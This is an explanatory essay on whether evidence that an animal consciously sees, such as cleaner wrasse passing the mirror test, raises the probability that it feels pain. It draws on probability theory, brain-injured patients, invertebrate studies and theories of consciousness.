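In the example, the test result is taken to support felt affect because it supports sight, and sight supports felt affect. Such a chain always holds when each step is a deductive entailment, but it can fail when each step only makes the next more likely. In Roche and Shogenji's example, learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more likely that a person is well paid, but it does not follow that being a philosopher makes it more likely that she is well paid.

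Similarly, a fish might pass the mark test by scraping at the mark until it bled, and then keep scraping just as hard. Its behaviour would be evidence of visual awareness, which might in general be evidence of a capacity for pain. But continuing to scrape the wound would be direct evidence against this fish feeling pain, and could outweigh the indirect support from its visual awareness.

The chain holds if V screens off E from A. This means that once we know whether V is true, E gives no further information about A. There are two equalities to satisfy:

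P(A given both V and E) = P(A given V)

P(A given E but not V) = P(A given not V)

According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg's *Screening off generalized* (2021), Eells and Sober proved in 1983 that this condition makes chains of probabilistic causes hold, and Shogenji noted in 2003 that it does the same for chains of support. Roche later showed that a weaker condition is enough, under which E may still bear on A after V is settled, provided that it does not count against A. The example of the imaginary fish that scrapes itself raw does not meet even the weaker condition.

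In the worked example the test was relevant to affect only through sight, so both equalities hold, and a little algebra gives the size of the effect:

P(A given E) − P(A) = [P(V given E) − P(V)] × [P(A given V) − P(A given not V)]

The first bracket is how far the test raises the probability of sight, from 0.4 to 0.8. The second is how much sight raises the probability of felt affect, from about 0.12 without it to 0.7 with it, a difference of 0.58. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.58 gives 0.23, so the test raises the probability of felt affect from 0.35 to 0.58. If either bracket is zero, the test is irrelevant to affect.

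The second bracket cannot exceed one, so under screening off the test cannot raise the probability of affect by more than it raises the probability of sight. *Dwindling Confirmation* (Shogenji and Roche 2014) proves more generally that, on many measures of support, support shrinks as the chain gets longer, and applies this result to testimony. Mirror evidence about pain is similar to a second-hand report, so we would expect it to be weaker than mirror evidence about sight.

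Roche and Shogenji showed that screening off also does not guarantee that acceptability passes along the chain. Suppose a claim is acceptable when its probability is at least 0.6. The test makes sight acceptable, at 0.8. If we were certain of sight, felt affect would also be acceptable, at 0.7. But the test leaves felt affect at 0.58, below the threshold. So even if the mirror test establishes sight, and sight would establish feeling, it doesn't follow that the mirror test establishes feeling. Mason and Lavery are right to object to that inference, even if there is a common factor and the test result is real evidence.

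Another kind of sceptic sets the first bracket to zero. Birch's essay is a conversation between three characters, who represent arguments he has with himself. One, Skepticus, argues from blindsight that an animal's visually guided behaviour, however complex, is no evidence that it sees consciously. In the worked example, this means that unseeing species would pass the test as often as seeing ones. If the pass rate is 60% for both, a pass leaves the probability of felt affect at 0.35. The moderate character, Moderus, replies that we credit other people with experiences because this best explains their behaviour, and that the same reasoning should apply to a dog chasing a ball. Moderus argues that explaining the dog's excitement by an unconscious counterpart invents a gulf between species for which there is no independent reason.

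Mason and Lavery can't adopt Skepticus's position, because they count the wrasse result as strong evidence of visual awareness. To claim that the result is no evidence about pain, they have to show that the second bracket is zero.

### If there is no common factor

They could argue that it is zero because no general capacity for experience exists. Perhaps the brain systems for sight and for pain evolved separately and each produce their own kind of experience. Then P(A given V) might equal P(A). This could be true even though Mason and Lavery place every component in the single category of phenomenal consciousness, because members of a category need not share a mechanism.

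This reply implies that sight can guarantee that an animal has some experience, and having some experience can support felt affect, without sight supporting felt affect. Suppose the starting probabilities are still 0.4 for sight and 0.35 for felt affect, but the two are independent and, for simplicity, no other kinds of experience are possible. The probability that an animal has at least one of them is 0.61. If we learn only that it has some experience, the probability of felt affect rises to 0.57, because we have ruled out the animals with neither. If we then learn that it sees, the probability falls back to 0.35. Support does not carry through from sight to affect because "some experience" does not screen off one from the other.

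Similarly, hearing that the neighbours have a pet makes it more likely that they have a dog. Finding out that they have a cat proves that they have a pet, but may cancel the support for their having a dog. So Mason and Lavery can consistently hold that the wrasse result refutes the claim that fish have no experience and that it does not change the probability that fish feel pain.

But if someone thought the neighbours had no pets because they believed the lease forbade all animals, seeing a cat on the windowsill should make them think a dog more likely, since the lease evidently permits animals or the neighbours ignore it. Sceptics who deny that fish have any experience because fish lack a cortex are in a similar position, so evidence of one component of consciousness in fish should make them think others more likely.

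The reply also fails for someone who only suspects that there is no common factor. Suppose a person gives even odds to the original example and to the version in which sight and affect are independent. For that person, learning that an animal sees raises the probability of felt affect from 0.35 to about 0.53, and a passed test raises it to about 0.47. The effect is half as large as before. Evidence about one component is strictly irrelevant to the other only if the person is nearly certain that nothing links them, or if links that favour affect happen to balance links that count against it.

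The worked example may also leave out some links between components. It treats the common factor as either present or absent, whereas Mason and Lavery think that consciousness probably comes in degrees. If animals with more of it tend to have both finer vision and a greater range of feeling, then impressive visual awareness could be evidence about affect even for someone already sure the animal is conscious. Birch and colleagues allow for such correlations between their dimensions. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if a small brain that devotes more tissue to vision has less left for other functions.

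### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

Doctors already have to make this kind of inference about people. Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. This condition was long called the vegetative state, though many doctors now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported scanning the brain of a woman with this diagnosis while asking her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same thing.

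In later versions of the test, patients imagine the activity for 30 seconds, relax when told to, and repeat. A few have answered questions this way, using one mental image for "yes" and another for "no". Doctors call the condition cognitive motor dissociation because the patient can think but can't visibly respond.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results from six centres. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) followed them mentally, as detected by brain scans or electrode recordings. Just over half of the 60 had shown another small sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. The tasks require a patient to understand language, and probably also to remember an instruction and concentrate for minutes at a time. Like the mirror test, they don't require feeling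 anything good or bad.

Graham (2018), in *Can they Feel?*, argues that these patients can nevertheless probably feel pain and pleasure. Graham accepts that being aware does not guarantee that a patient can feel either. But a patient must be aware to feel pain, so finding that a patient is aware removes one major reason to doubt that they can feel it.

The rest of the case for pain depends on how brain areas are connected. Steven Laureys and colleagues applied strong electrical stimulation to a nerve in the arm of 15 patients diagnosed as vegetative. In all 15, the signal activated the primary somatosensory cortex but went no further, and that area was disconnected from the higher areas that researchers think are necessary for awareness. Mélanie Boly and colleagues later gave similar stimulation to five minimally conscious patients, who show inconsistent but repeatable signs of awareness.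 It activated the whole network that usually responds to painful stimuli, including the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps make pain unpleasant. No area was less active than in healthy people, and the areas were still connected to one another.

Graham reasons that awareness and felt pain both need widespread connections across the cortex. Patients who follow commands must have kept enough of these connections to be aware, so they have probably kept the ones needed for pain. On this view, following commands is evidence of pain because it is evidence of connectivity. Graham infers that the connections within the pain network are intact in these patients but does not cite a study that measured them. The studies of the other patients were also small.

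The argument is still much stronger than a parallel one about wrasse. Nearly every adult human can feel pain, and the patient almost certainly could before the injury, so the doctor only has to ask whether the injury destroyed that capacity. Suppose 95% of the people who stay aware after such injuries can feel pain. A doctor who started with even odds that the patient was aware, and then became certain of it, should raise the probability that the patient can feel pain from about 0.48 to 0.95. A wrasse has no earlier state to compare with, and there is no uncontroversial example of a fish that feels pain to show what fish brains normally do.

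Knowledge of the injury can also weaken the inference, as Graham's discussion of pleasure shows. In rodents, the ventral pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, is the only known area where damage abolishes normal pleasure in tastes. People with damage there have reported losing the ability to enjoy things. The brain region that contains it is often shrunken in patients with disorders of consciousness. But Graham notes that patients with less shrinkage nearby tend to be more awake, so those awake enough to follow commands may have kept what they need to feel pleasure.

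However, the ventral pallidum seems to produce a liking reaction that can be unconscious. Graham uses the default mode network, a set of brain areas most active when a person is at rest, to account for the conscious feeling. Its connections are stronger in patients with higher levels of consciousness, and it overlaps with areas that researchers have linked to the experience of pleasure. This part of the argument is more speculative, and Graham knew of no study that had tested whether these patients can feel pleasure. If a scan showed that an injury had destroyed a patient's ventral pallidum, the patient's ability to imagine playing tennis would be poor evidence of enjoyment.

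Graham also relies on studies in which some patients diagnosed as vegetative showed activity in pain-related brain areas. In the largest, Alexandra Markl and colleagues stimulated a finger in 30 patients, nine of whom showed activity in areas associated with the affective side of pain. Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, caution that many of these areas also respond to threats, to preparing a movement, and to harmless stimuli that catch the attention. They recommend that doctors estimate the probability of pain by combining signs of nociception with signs that the brain can still support consciousness. On their view, the same cingulate activity is better evidence of pain in a patient who follows commands than in one who shows no sign of awareness.

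Others doubt that felt pain needs the cortical connections. Wade and Hanrahan (2025), in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, emphasise networks in the brainstem and midbrain that respond to harmful stimuli and often survive when the cortex is badly damaged. They think unconscious patients who groan and grimace at something that would normally hurt probably do have an unpleasant experience, though they don't understand it and probably don't remember it afterwards. Mason and Lavery would not accept this evidence, because they think animals can show apparent emotion even after losing the use of their cerebrum. But if Wade and Hanrahan are right, following commands and feeling pain depend on largely different parts of the brain. Patients who fail the scanner test would then also have a good chance of feeling pain, and passing it would raise that chance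 by less.

Failing the test is weak evidence in any case. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly respond to commands at the bedside, and only 38% of them passed. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) describes a woman who failed a similar test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins therefore recommends that doctors seriously consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, whatever their scans show.

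Some patients can be asked whether they are in pain. The BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* reported in 2012 on a 39-year-old Canadian whom doctors had believed to be vegetative since a car accident 12 years earlier. Owen's team asked him in the scanner whether he was in pain, and his brain activity indicated that he was not. His doctors could not have inferred this from his awareness. The answer did not prove that he was capable of pain, since someone who could never feel it would give the same answer. To judge whether he was capable of it, his doctors still had to rely on what they knew about other people. Similarly, to estimate how likely a wrasse that has sight is to have felt affect, one would need to know how often the two occur together in other species.

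## Whether sensing and feeling come apart between species

In *Varieties of Subjectivity* (2020), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared species to see whether sensing might have evolved without feeling, or feeling without sensing. People see objects, combine what they see with what they hear and touch, and find some events good and others bad. He asked whether such features form a "tight package", or whether some evolved before others, so that an animal could have only some of them.

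He concentrated on the sensory and evaluative sides of experience. Most of the evidence, though, is about how finely an animal senses its surroundings and how far its behaviour depends on treating things as good or bad for it. An animal might have both capacities without having any experience. Even if the capacities vary independently between species, that would not show that the experiences do too.

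### Two candidates

In a 2017 talk, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith mapped sensing and evaluation onto the evolutionary tree. He used eyes to track sensing. High-resolution eyes have evolved perhaps three or four times, and they occur in vertebrates, in cephalopods such as octopuses, and in arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. He used instrumental learning, in which an animal learns from the good or bad results of its actions, to track evaluation. Vertebrates, cephalopods and bees all learn this way, but he knew of no solid evidence that spiders do, despite their complex behaviour.

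This suggested that an animal could have keen senses and a more robotic way of valuing things. Godfrey-Smith thought the combination would suit many land arthropods, which often live short lives and carry out a fixed series of complicated actions. A fly steering between leaves must process a lot of visual information but may have few decisions to make about what is worth doing.

The opposite case would be an animal with a poorer sense of its surroundings but a stronger sense of whether things are going well or badly. He had no clear example and said only "perhaps" of gastropods (slugs and snails), which have fairly simple eyes but are capable of some instrumental learning.

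It is much harder to show that a species lacks a kind of learning than to show that it has it, and Godfrey-Smith left wasps off the published version of his chart after finding one report of such learning in a wasp. He thought that if the chart was wrong, it probably made the gaps between groups look too wide. Closer To Truth quotes him as saying only that a sharp divergence "seems possible in principle".

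The same chart gives some support to the idea that sensing and feeling come as a package. Vertebrates and cephalopods include animals with both sharp eyes and rich evaluation, and so do arthropods, if we count bees. But the sample is small. The many thousands of fish species inherited their kind of eye from a common ancestor, so they count as one case. Sharp eyesight has only three or four independent origins, which is too few for a useful estimate of how often the two capacities occur together.

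### Sea slugs after an injury

The best-studied gastropod is *Aplysia californica*, a large sea slug. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (Walters, 2018) reviews evidence that electric shocks and injuries make it more sensitive. A single shock strengthens its withdrawal reflexes over its whole body for hours, and several shocks spaced over hours or days strengthen them for days or weeks. One to three weeks after a deep cut through half the tail, nociceptors beside the wound respond to lighter pressure than usual, while those further away do not. Slugs also become more sensitive after lobsters attack them, so the effect does not require electric shock.

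This increase in sensitivity, called sensitisation, is poor evidence of feeling by itself. According to *Immediate and Persistent Transcriptional Correlates of Long-Term Sensitization Training*, it occurs across the entire animal kingdom, so it cannot separate animals that feel from animals that don't. Researchers can even produce a cellular version of it in a dish, and nobody concluded from this work that the cells were in pain. When *Aplysia* nociceptors are grown with the motor neurons that drive withdrawal and repeatedly given serotonin, the connections between the cells stay stronger for a day or more.

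Slugs showed something closer to fear in a learning experiment that paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock. According to the philosopher Walter Veit, the smell alone later made the slugs freeze and stop feeding, and a light touch in the presence of the smell made them withdraw and escape. The smell had changed how they responded to both food and touch, so its effect was more than a single fixed reaction. Godfrey-Smith called their condition a "pervasive state of negative readiness".

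Such a state would be useful to *Aplysia*, which heals very well and lives longer than many insects. A soft animal that can recover from a wound benefits from staying cautious until it heals. In an experiment that supports this, researchers temporarily blocked the nociceptors of squid during an injury, and more of these squid died when they later met predatory fish. Walters writes that an injured animal must maintain a functional "awareness" of its vulnerability, but puts "awareness" in quotation marks and says that nobody can conclusively assess conscious emotion in non-human animals.

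It is also doubtful that *Aplysia* evaluates without sensing much. Its eyes are simple, but in the learning experiment it recognised the smell of shrimp. If it consciously smelled the shrimp and felt afraid, it would have both kinds of experience and lack only sharp vision. Sea elephants, which are gastropods that swim freely and hunt, have eyes that come close to the sharpest class.

### Insects and their wounds

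For insects, the main evidence of poor evaluation was a short 1984 review by Eisemann and colleagues. It described insects as carrying on after severe injuries, without limping on a damaged leg or refusing to feed or mate because of a damaged abdomen. Some keep eating or mating while a predator eats them. Godfrey-Smith relied on this review in 2020 and wrote that nobody had ever seen an insect tend a wound.

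That claim was too strong even given the evidence available in 1984. Veit points out that Eisemann and colleagues themselves cited an experiment in which cockroaches groomed a puncture in the abdomen. They discounted it because the grooming was bad for the wound. But people also scratch wounds that would heal better if left alone.

Later experiments looked for wound care directly. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched one antenna of each bee with a probe heated to 65°C. During the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one. They also groomed it more than other bees did after a touch from an unheated probe or no touch.

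Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, burned or cut off one foot of black garden ants under anaesthetic. Twenty minutes after the anaesthetic, 13 of 30 burned ants were limping, compared with one of 30 uninjured ants. A day later, six burned ants were limping, few enough that the difference from uninjured ants could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had counted the absence of limping as evidence against pain, but the burned ants may have limped because the injured foot didn't work properly.

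The researchers also put ants on a plate that slowly heated up. Uninjured ants prefer 32°C to room temperature but avoid 38°C. Four days after losing a foot, ants began to speed up at 36°C, whereas uninjured ants did so at 38°C. The amputees also began to spend more of their time moving at 38°C, compared with 40°C for uninjured ants. The results for burned ants were inconsistent. They began to spend more time moving at 38°C, like the amputees, but sped up only at 40°C, a higher temperature than for uninjured ants. Vorjans and colleagues stress that measurements of this kind never prove pain.

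Earlier work on adult fruit flies found that, three weeks after losing a leg, the flies tried to escape heat they would have tolerated before the injury. Headless flies could not complete the escape, so the response is more than a local reflex.

These results remove much of the contrast with gastropods. If lasting sensitivity after an injury is a sign of evaluation in sea slugs, it is also one in ants. The results also weaken Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that an animal that undergoes metamorphosis might move from one side of the split between sensing and feeling to the other. Fruit fly larvae have only 12 light-sensing cells and become more sensitive after injury. Adults see well and had seemed indifferent to damage, but they turn out to become more sensitive too.

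Responses to injury may be a poor test of whether insects have feelings. Most insects cannot regrow a limb, and an adult with a short life gains little from resting an injured one. SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), a summary of Birch's book, reports his conclusion that focusing on pain "does not serve insects well". Birch looked instead at moods, working memory and attention. He thought none of these established sentience, but each made it more probable.

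Some of the best evidence on moods comes from bees. After experimenters shook honeybees, the bees became more pessimistic, meaning they were more likely to treat an ambiguous signal as bad. An unexpected reward made bumblebees more optimistic, and the effect depended on dopamine, a chemical that also helps process reward in mammals. Flies may have moods too. According to *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, male fruit flies seek out alcohol when deprived of chances to mate.

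Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2022 that bumblebees also make trade-offs, weighing heat against sugar concentration when choosing between feeders. Birds and fish will dose themselves with painkillers, which researchers have taken as evidence of pain, but a study that looked for the same behaviour in honeybees, using morphine, did not find it. Veit argues, however, that an animal that feels no pain from a wound might still feel hunger or thirst.

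Bees are therefore poor examples of sensing without evaluation. But nobody has tested most of the about 5.5 million insect species. Godfrey-Smith cites the biologist Shelley Adamo's point that natural selection keeps insect brains small, so a species probably has only as much of a reward system as it needs. An insect with a simpler life than a bee's might have sharp eyes and very little evaluation.

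### Veit's argument that feeling came first

Veit doubts that any animal has conscious sensory experiences but no feelings. He thinks that if insects are conscious, they probably have experiences that feel good or bad as well as sensory ones, though he does not insist that they are conscious.

Veit (2022), in *The Origins of Consciousness or the War of the Five Dimensions*, argues that evaluation came first among the five dimensions that Birch and colleagues proposed. He begins by eliminating three of them. Unity and temporality are ways of organising experiences, so some experiences probably existed before either, and he argues that the most basic experiences do not require a sense of self. He then gives two main reasons for putting evaluation before sensing.

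An animal constantly has to choose between actions that serve different needs, such as feeding and hiding. Feelings of good and bad would be useful because they would let it compare these actions on a single scale. Veit calls the difficulty of making these trade-offs over a whole life "pathological complexity", and thinks feelings evolved to deal with it during the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

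The other reason is that human brains process much sensory information unconsciously, so keen senses are not enough to produce experience. Veit finds it plausible that we consciously experience only the sensory signals that enter the brain's affect system. On this account, sensory experience came later, as animals learned to tell apart more of the things they valued.

Daichi Suzuki objected that an animal with evaluative experience alone would have nothing to evaluate, and would live in a "hedonic dream". Veit replied in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that the animal's senses would still work, but unconsciously. A bad feeling could make the animal stop what it was doing even if it had no experience of the action or its surroundings. The partly blind patients who felt worse in response to a stimulus they could not see show that part of this is possible, though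 they had many other conscious sensations.

Veit's second reason has a more serious weakness, because it also applies to evaluation. Some human affect seems to be unconscious too, as with the patient who could not taste but kept choosing the sweet drink. If unconscious sensing shows that sensing is not enough for experience, unconscious affect shows the same about evaluation. The philosopher Christian de Weerd has asked whether the Cambrian animals might have evaluated things without consciousness, and Veit left his answer for another paper.

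Even if feeling did evolve first, sensory experience might not require it now. Whales descend from animals that walked, but they no longer have hind legs. Similarly, a lineage could evolve feelings, then sensory experience, and later lose the feelings.

This is more than a logical possibility for insects, because their marine relatives seem to evaluate things quite richly. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells, then offered them an empty shell 20 seconds after the last shock. The shocked crabs reached it sooner than unshocked crabs, spent less time inspecting it, and were more likely to move in. The delay rules out a simple reflex. If some insects have very little evaluation, their ancestors may have lost it on land. Veit recognises that this changes the question his theory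 faces from how sensory experience could arise alone to how it could survive alone. To answer it, he needs to show that sensory states are conscious only while they feed into a working affect system.

### From seeing to feeling, but not back

If Veit is right that sensory experience always depends on feeling, an animal that consciously sees must also have felt affect. An animal could still feel good or bad without any sensory experience. In the invented group of 100 species used earlier, Veit's view would rule out the 12 with conscious sight but no felt affect, but not the 7 with felt affect but no conscious sight.

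This would contradict Mason and Lavery's second premise. Someone who gave the wrasse a 0.8 probability of conscious sight after the mirror test would have to give it at least a 0.8 probability of felt affect, compared with 0.58 in the original example. Mason and Lavery count the mirror result as strong evidence of conscious sight, so they would have to count it as evidence of felt affect too, unless their probability for felt affect was already at least as high as their new probability for conscious sight.

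But a sceptic can use the same link to argue in the other direction. On Veit's view, anyone who thinks fish probably have no feelings must also think they probably don't see consciously. A sceptic could then conclude, like Skepticus in Birch's dialogue, that the wrasse passed the mirror test using unconscious vision. So the link supports the claim that an animal has feelings only if there is a separate reason to think its vision is conscious.

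It also wouldn't establish whether fish feel pain. Veit is willing to accept that insects feel no pain, because he thinks they may have other feelings. By the same reasoning, a wrasse that consciously sees would have to feel something good or bad, but this might be hunger or thirst rather than pain from a hook in its mouth.

We cannot tell from the evidence on slugs and insects whether Veit or Godfrey-Smith is right about experience. An insect with keen senses and crude evaluation might have sensory experience alone, crude feelings, or no experience at all. Bumblebees have both keen senses and flexible evaluation, but we cannot conclude from this that conscious sight and felt affect can occur together without assuming that bumblebees are conscious, which a sceptic doubts.

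Suzuki raised this problem about gastropods, pointing out that even the single-celled *Paramecium* perceives things in some sense, and that we cannot tell from an animal's score for perception or evaluation whether it is conscious. Veit agreed that gastropods might not be conscious, despite their evaluative capacities. He would want evidence that they face complex trade-offs in their lives and can weigh one motive against another before confidently crediting them with experience. Bumblebees have weighed motives against each other in an experiment. By that standard they are better candidates for felt affect than sea slugs are, which is the opposite of what Godfrey-Smith's split would suggest. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Birch is also cautious about gastropods, classing them as a priority for investigation and not as candidates for sentience.

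A gradualist theory could narrow the gap between capacities and experience. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, suggests that what we call experience may be a cluster of biological features with separate histories, and that an animal can have it to some degree. If so, once we have described all the relevant capacities, we might not need to ask whether experience is also present. Tim Bayne and colleagues reject this kind of view, arguing that a creature either has a subjective point of view or doesn't, just as a country either belongs to the United Nations or doesn't.

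Godfrey-Smith compares experience with life, which biologists came to understand as a cluster of capacities, some involved in metabolism and others in reproduction. Viruses have only part of the cluster, since they reproduce with the help of a host cell but have no metabolism of their own. Anyone who sees an animal give birth can still be certain that it has a metabolism. Viruses don't weaken that inference because biologists can tell them from animals, whereas biologists have no comparable way to identify an animal that consciously sees but feels nothing.

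## What theories of consciousness say about how the components are linked

A theory of consciousness would specify what turns brain activity into an experience. We could then ask whether an animal might meet that condition for sight but not for affect. No theory is generally accepted, and most were designed to explain human vision, not pain or pleasure. But each has consequences for Mason and Lavery's second premise, and these differ greatly.

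In 2000 the philosopher John Searle contrasted two pictures of experience. In the building-block picture, the brain produces the sight of red, the taste of beer and an ache by separate processes, then joins them into a conscious mind. In the unified-field picture, a creature has a single field of experience that begins when it wakes, and seeing something red modifies that field. Searle preferred the second picture, arguing that only someone already conscious can have a visual experience, and that a person who wakes in a dark, silent room is fully conscious while perceiving almost nothing. If the blocks were independent, an unconscious patient should be able to experience a flash of red and nothing else, which he thought unlikely.

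If experience is built from separate blocks, finding one block in a fish is weak evidence about the others. If experience is a single field, as Searle argued, a fish that consciously sees must have the field, and the remaining question is whether anything can make it pleasant or unpleasant. Searle also thought that every conscious state is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree, which would mean that the fish's experience is too. But he was describing people, and his argument doesn't rule out a field that is never pleasant or unpleasant.

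### Local theories

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is close to the building-block picture. When light reaches the eye, a first wave of signals passes up through the visual areas of the brain in about a tenth of a second. This wave is enough to pick out features such as edges, but Lamme thinks it is unconscious, and that we see something consciously only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, calls this a local theory because, on Lamme's view, loops within the visual areas are enough for experience.

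Semir Zeki argues that visual consciousness itself has separate parts. Some patients with brain damage cannot see colour but can see movement, and at least one patient had the reverse problem. In experiments, people also became aware of a change in colour slightly before a simultaneous change in direction of movement. He concluded that each visual area produces its own "microconsciousness", and that the brain binds these together later.

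Both theories are about vision, but they extend naturally to affect. An animal would feel pain if the circuits that process pain had the right kind of activity, whatever was happening in its visual areas. Conscious sight would then be only weak evidence of felt affect. A brain with feedback loops in one system may well have them in others, but conscious sight would not show whether the animal had pain circuits at all. These theories are more favourable to Mason and Lavery than any of the others.

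However, local theories also weaken the claim that the wrasse sees consciously. To pass the mirror test, a fish has to use what it sees to control its behaviour. Gottlieb points out that, on Lamme's theory, we should expect experience and this kind of access each to occur without the other, so neither explains the other. The two might still usually occur together, but someone who relies on a local theory to separate sight from pain cannot so easily treat passing the mirror test as strong evidence of conscious sight.

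### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. Attention selects one representation, amplifies it and places it in working memory, where all the other systems can use it at once. A perceptual state is conscious when and because it enters this shared workspace.

The workspace would be a common factor like the one in the invented example of 100 species. An animal that consciously sees must have a workspace. It can also feel pain if it has signals that mark damage as bad and those signals can enter the workspace. Gottlieb notes that diagrams of the workspace usually include an evaluative system among the specialised systems connected to it.

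The theory can explain why sight and felt affect can occur separately in people even though both depend on one system. The Pakistani children who cannot feel pain have a workspace, but no pain signals reach it. In the patient who kept choosing the sweet drink without tasting it, a signal of value influenced behaviour without entering the workspace.

How strongly conscious sight supports felt affect then depends on how the brain is connected. If a fish with a workspace would very probably have affective signals that enter it, conscious sight makes felt affect very probable too. If not, felt affect remains improbable even in a fish that sees consciously. Workspace theory does not determine which is right, so a biologist would need to know which part of a fish's brain acts as a workspace and how the fish's systems for value connect to it.

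### Higher-order theories and emotion

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a fish that detected a mark, remembered it and acted on it would not experience the mark unless it also represented itself as seeing it. David Rosenthal's version requires a thought about one's own mental state, and therefore a concept of oneself, while Hakwan Lau's requires only an automatic mechanism that distinguishes genuine perceptual signals from noise.

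Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown applied the approach to emotion in 2017. LeDoux had spent decades studying how rats respond to threats, and thinks that the circuits in the amygdala and nearby areas that make an animal freeze do not themselves produce fear. On their account, a person feels fear when networks in the cortex combine signals from those circuits with memories and with a representation of the person as being in danger. They propose that the same networks produce conscious sight from different inputs.

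An animal that consciously sees would therefore meet one demanding requirement for felt affect, the capacity to represent its own mental states, but it might not meet the others. Consciously seeing an apple requires the animal to represent its seeing, whereas fear, according to LeDoux and Brown, requires it to represent itself as the one in danger. Evidence about how an animal represents itself could then be more informative about fear than further evidence of conscious sight. It is less clear how far this applies to pain, which may not require such a complex idea of oneself.

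Under these theories, most animals also start with a low probability of having any experience. Gottlieb says that fruit flies can learn to connect a visual signal with an event up to 20 seconds later, but he considers it extremely unlikely that they would qualify as conscious under higher-order theories, because there is no evidence that they can represent themselves as themselves. He is more open-minded about other animals, and mentions that cleaner fish have passed the mirror test, which researchers often treat as evidence of a self-concept. However, an animal could have a concept of its own body without having a concept of its own pain.

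### One kind of learning as a marker for eight capacities

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a way to look for conscious animals without first choosing a theory of consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, explain it by comparison with research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for life. Some have proposed heredity that can produce an open-ended range of forms as a single marker for the whole list, arguing that such heredity could not have arisen in a world without living things.

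The proposed marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning, in which an animal can keep forming new associations throughout its life. It can learn about an unfamiliar combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell. It can connect that object with something that happens after the object has gone (trace conditioning), and then connect a further stimulus with the object, building a chain. It can also quickly revise the value it gives to any of these when circumstances change.

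Birch and colleagues argue that this learning requires eight hallmarks of consciousness, which together are enough to make a living organism a subject of experience. They do not claim that any of the eight is necessary.

| Hallmark | Why the learning is thought to require it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility: different systems share information from the senses, memory and evaluation | To combine information from several senses |
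| Binding: perceiving a blue box, and not just blueness and boxness | To treat a combination of features as one stimulus |
| Selective attention | To pick the stimulus out from its background |
| Intentionality: representing the world and one's own body | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of associations |
| An evaluative system | To learn from good and bad results |
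| Agency and embodiment | To choose actions and learn their consequences |
| Registering the difference between self and other | To tell changes it caused from changes it did not |

Evaluation is on the list, so a fish with this kind of learning must be able to assign value. Goldfish have shown trace conditioning, second-order conditioning (the chaining of associations) and learning about new combinations of features, though researchers tested these separately. Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates have the full set of these abilities.

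The inference from conscious sight is less direct, because the learning is only a positive marker, and an animal that lacks it might still be conscious. But Birch and colleagues also predict that a person can apply this kind of learning only to stimuli they consciously experience, and that experience of a stimulus and its availability for such learning "should come and go together". If the same is true of fish, a fish that consciously sees an object can also learn that it is good or bad and later revise what it learned, so conscious sight would be excellent evidence of evaluation.

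It would be somewhat weaker evidence of felt affect, because the eight hallmarks might be enough to make an animal a subject of experience even if it doesn't experience each of them. Birch and colleagues think that all eight have an experiential side in conscious animals, which for evaluation would presumably be feeling good or bad. Someone who thinks that human brains assign some values unconsciously can accept the rest of the framework and doubt that evaluation in fish involves such feelings.

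Evidence for the prediction about humans is mixed. In a 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and, after a gap, felt a puff of air in the eye. Only those who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in time. But Gottlieb cites a 2012 study in which sleeping people showed trace conditioning. The blind man who learned to fear a visual signal does not count against the prediction, which allows simple conditioning without conscious sight.

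Birch and colleagues also predict that the elements of this learning tend to occur together. A species that has trace conditioning should be more likely to have second-order conditioning, although some species may have one without the other. Brain damage that impairs one element should impair the others to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also affect learning about new combinations of features. These predictions are about learning, but similar correlations across species, during development and among patients would support a link between components of consciousness.

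### Do the hallmarks belong together?

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that unlimited associative learning can serve as a single marker for all the hallmarks of consciousness. In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* (2021), she argues that some parts of this learning are simply laboratory tests for particular hallmarks. Learning about a compound stimulus tests for binding, trace conditioning for integration over time, and learning from reward for an evaluative system. The other hallmarks, such as agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other, have more to do with how an animal represents its own body moving through space. Irvine thinks researchers should look for these in other ways, such as studying how animals control their actions.

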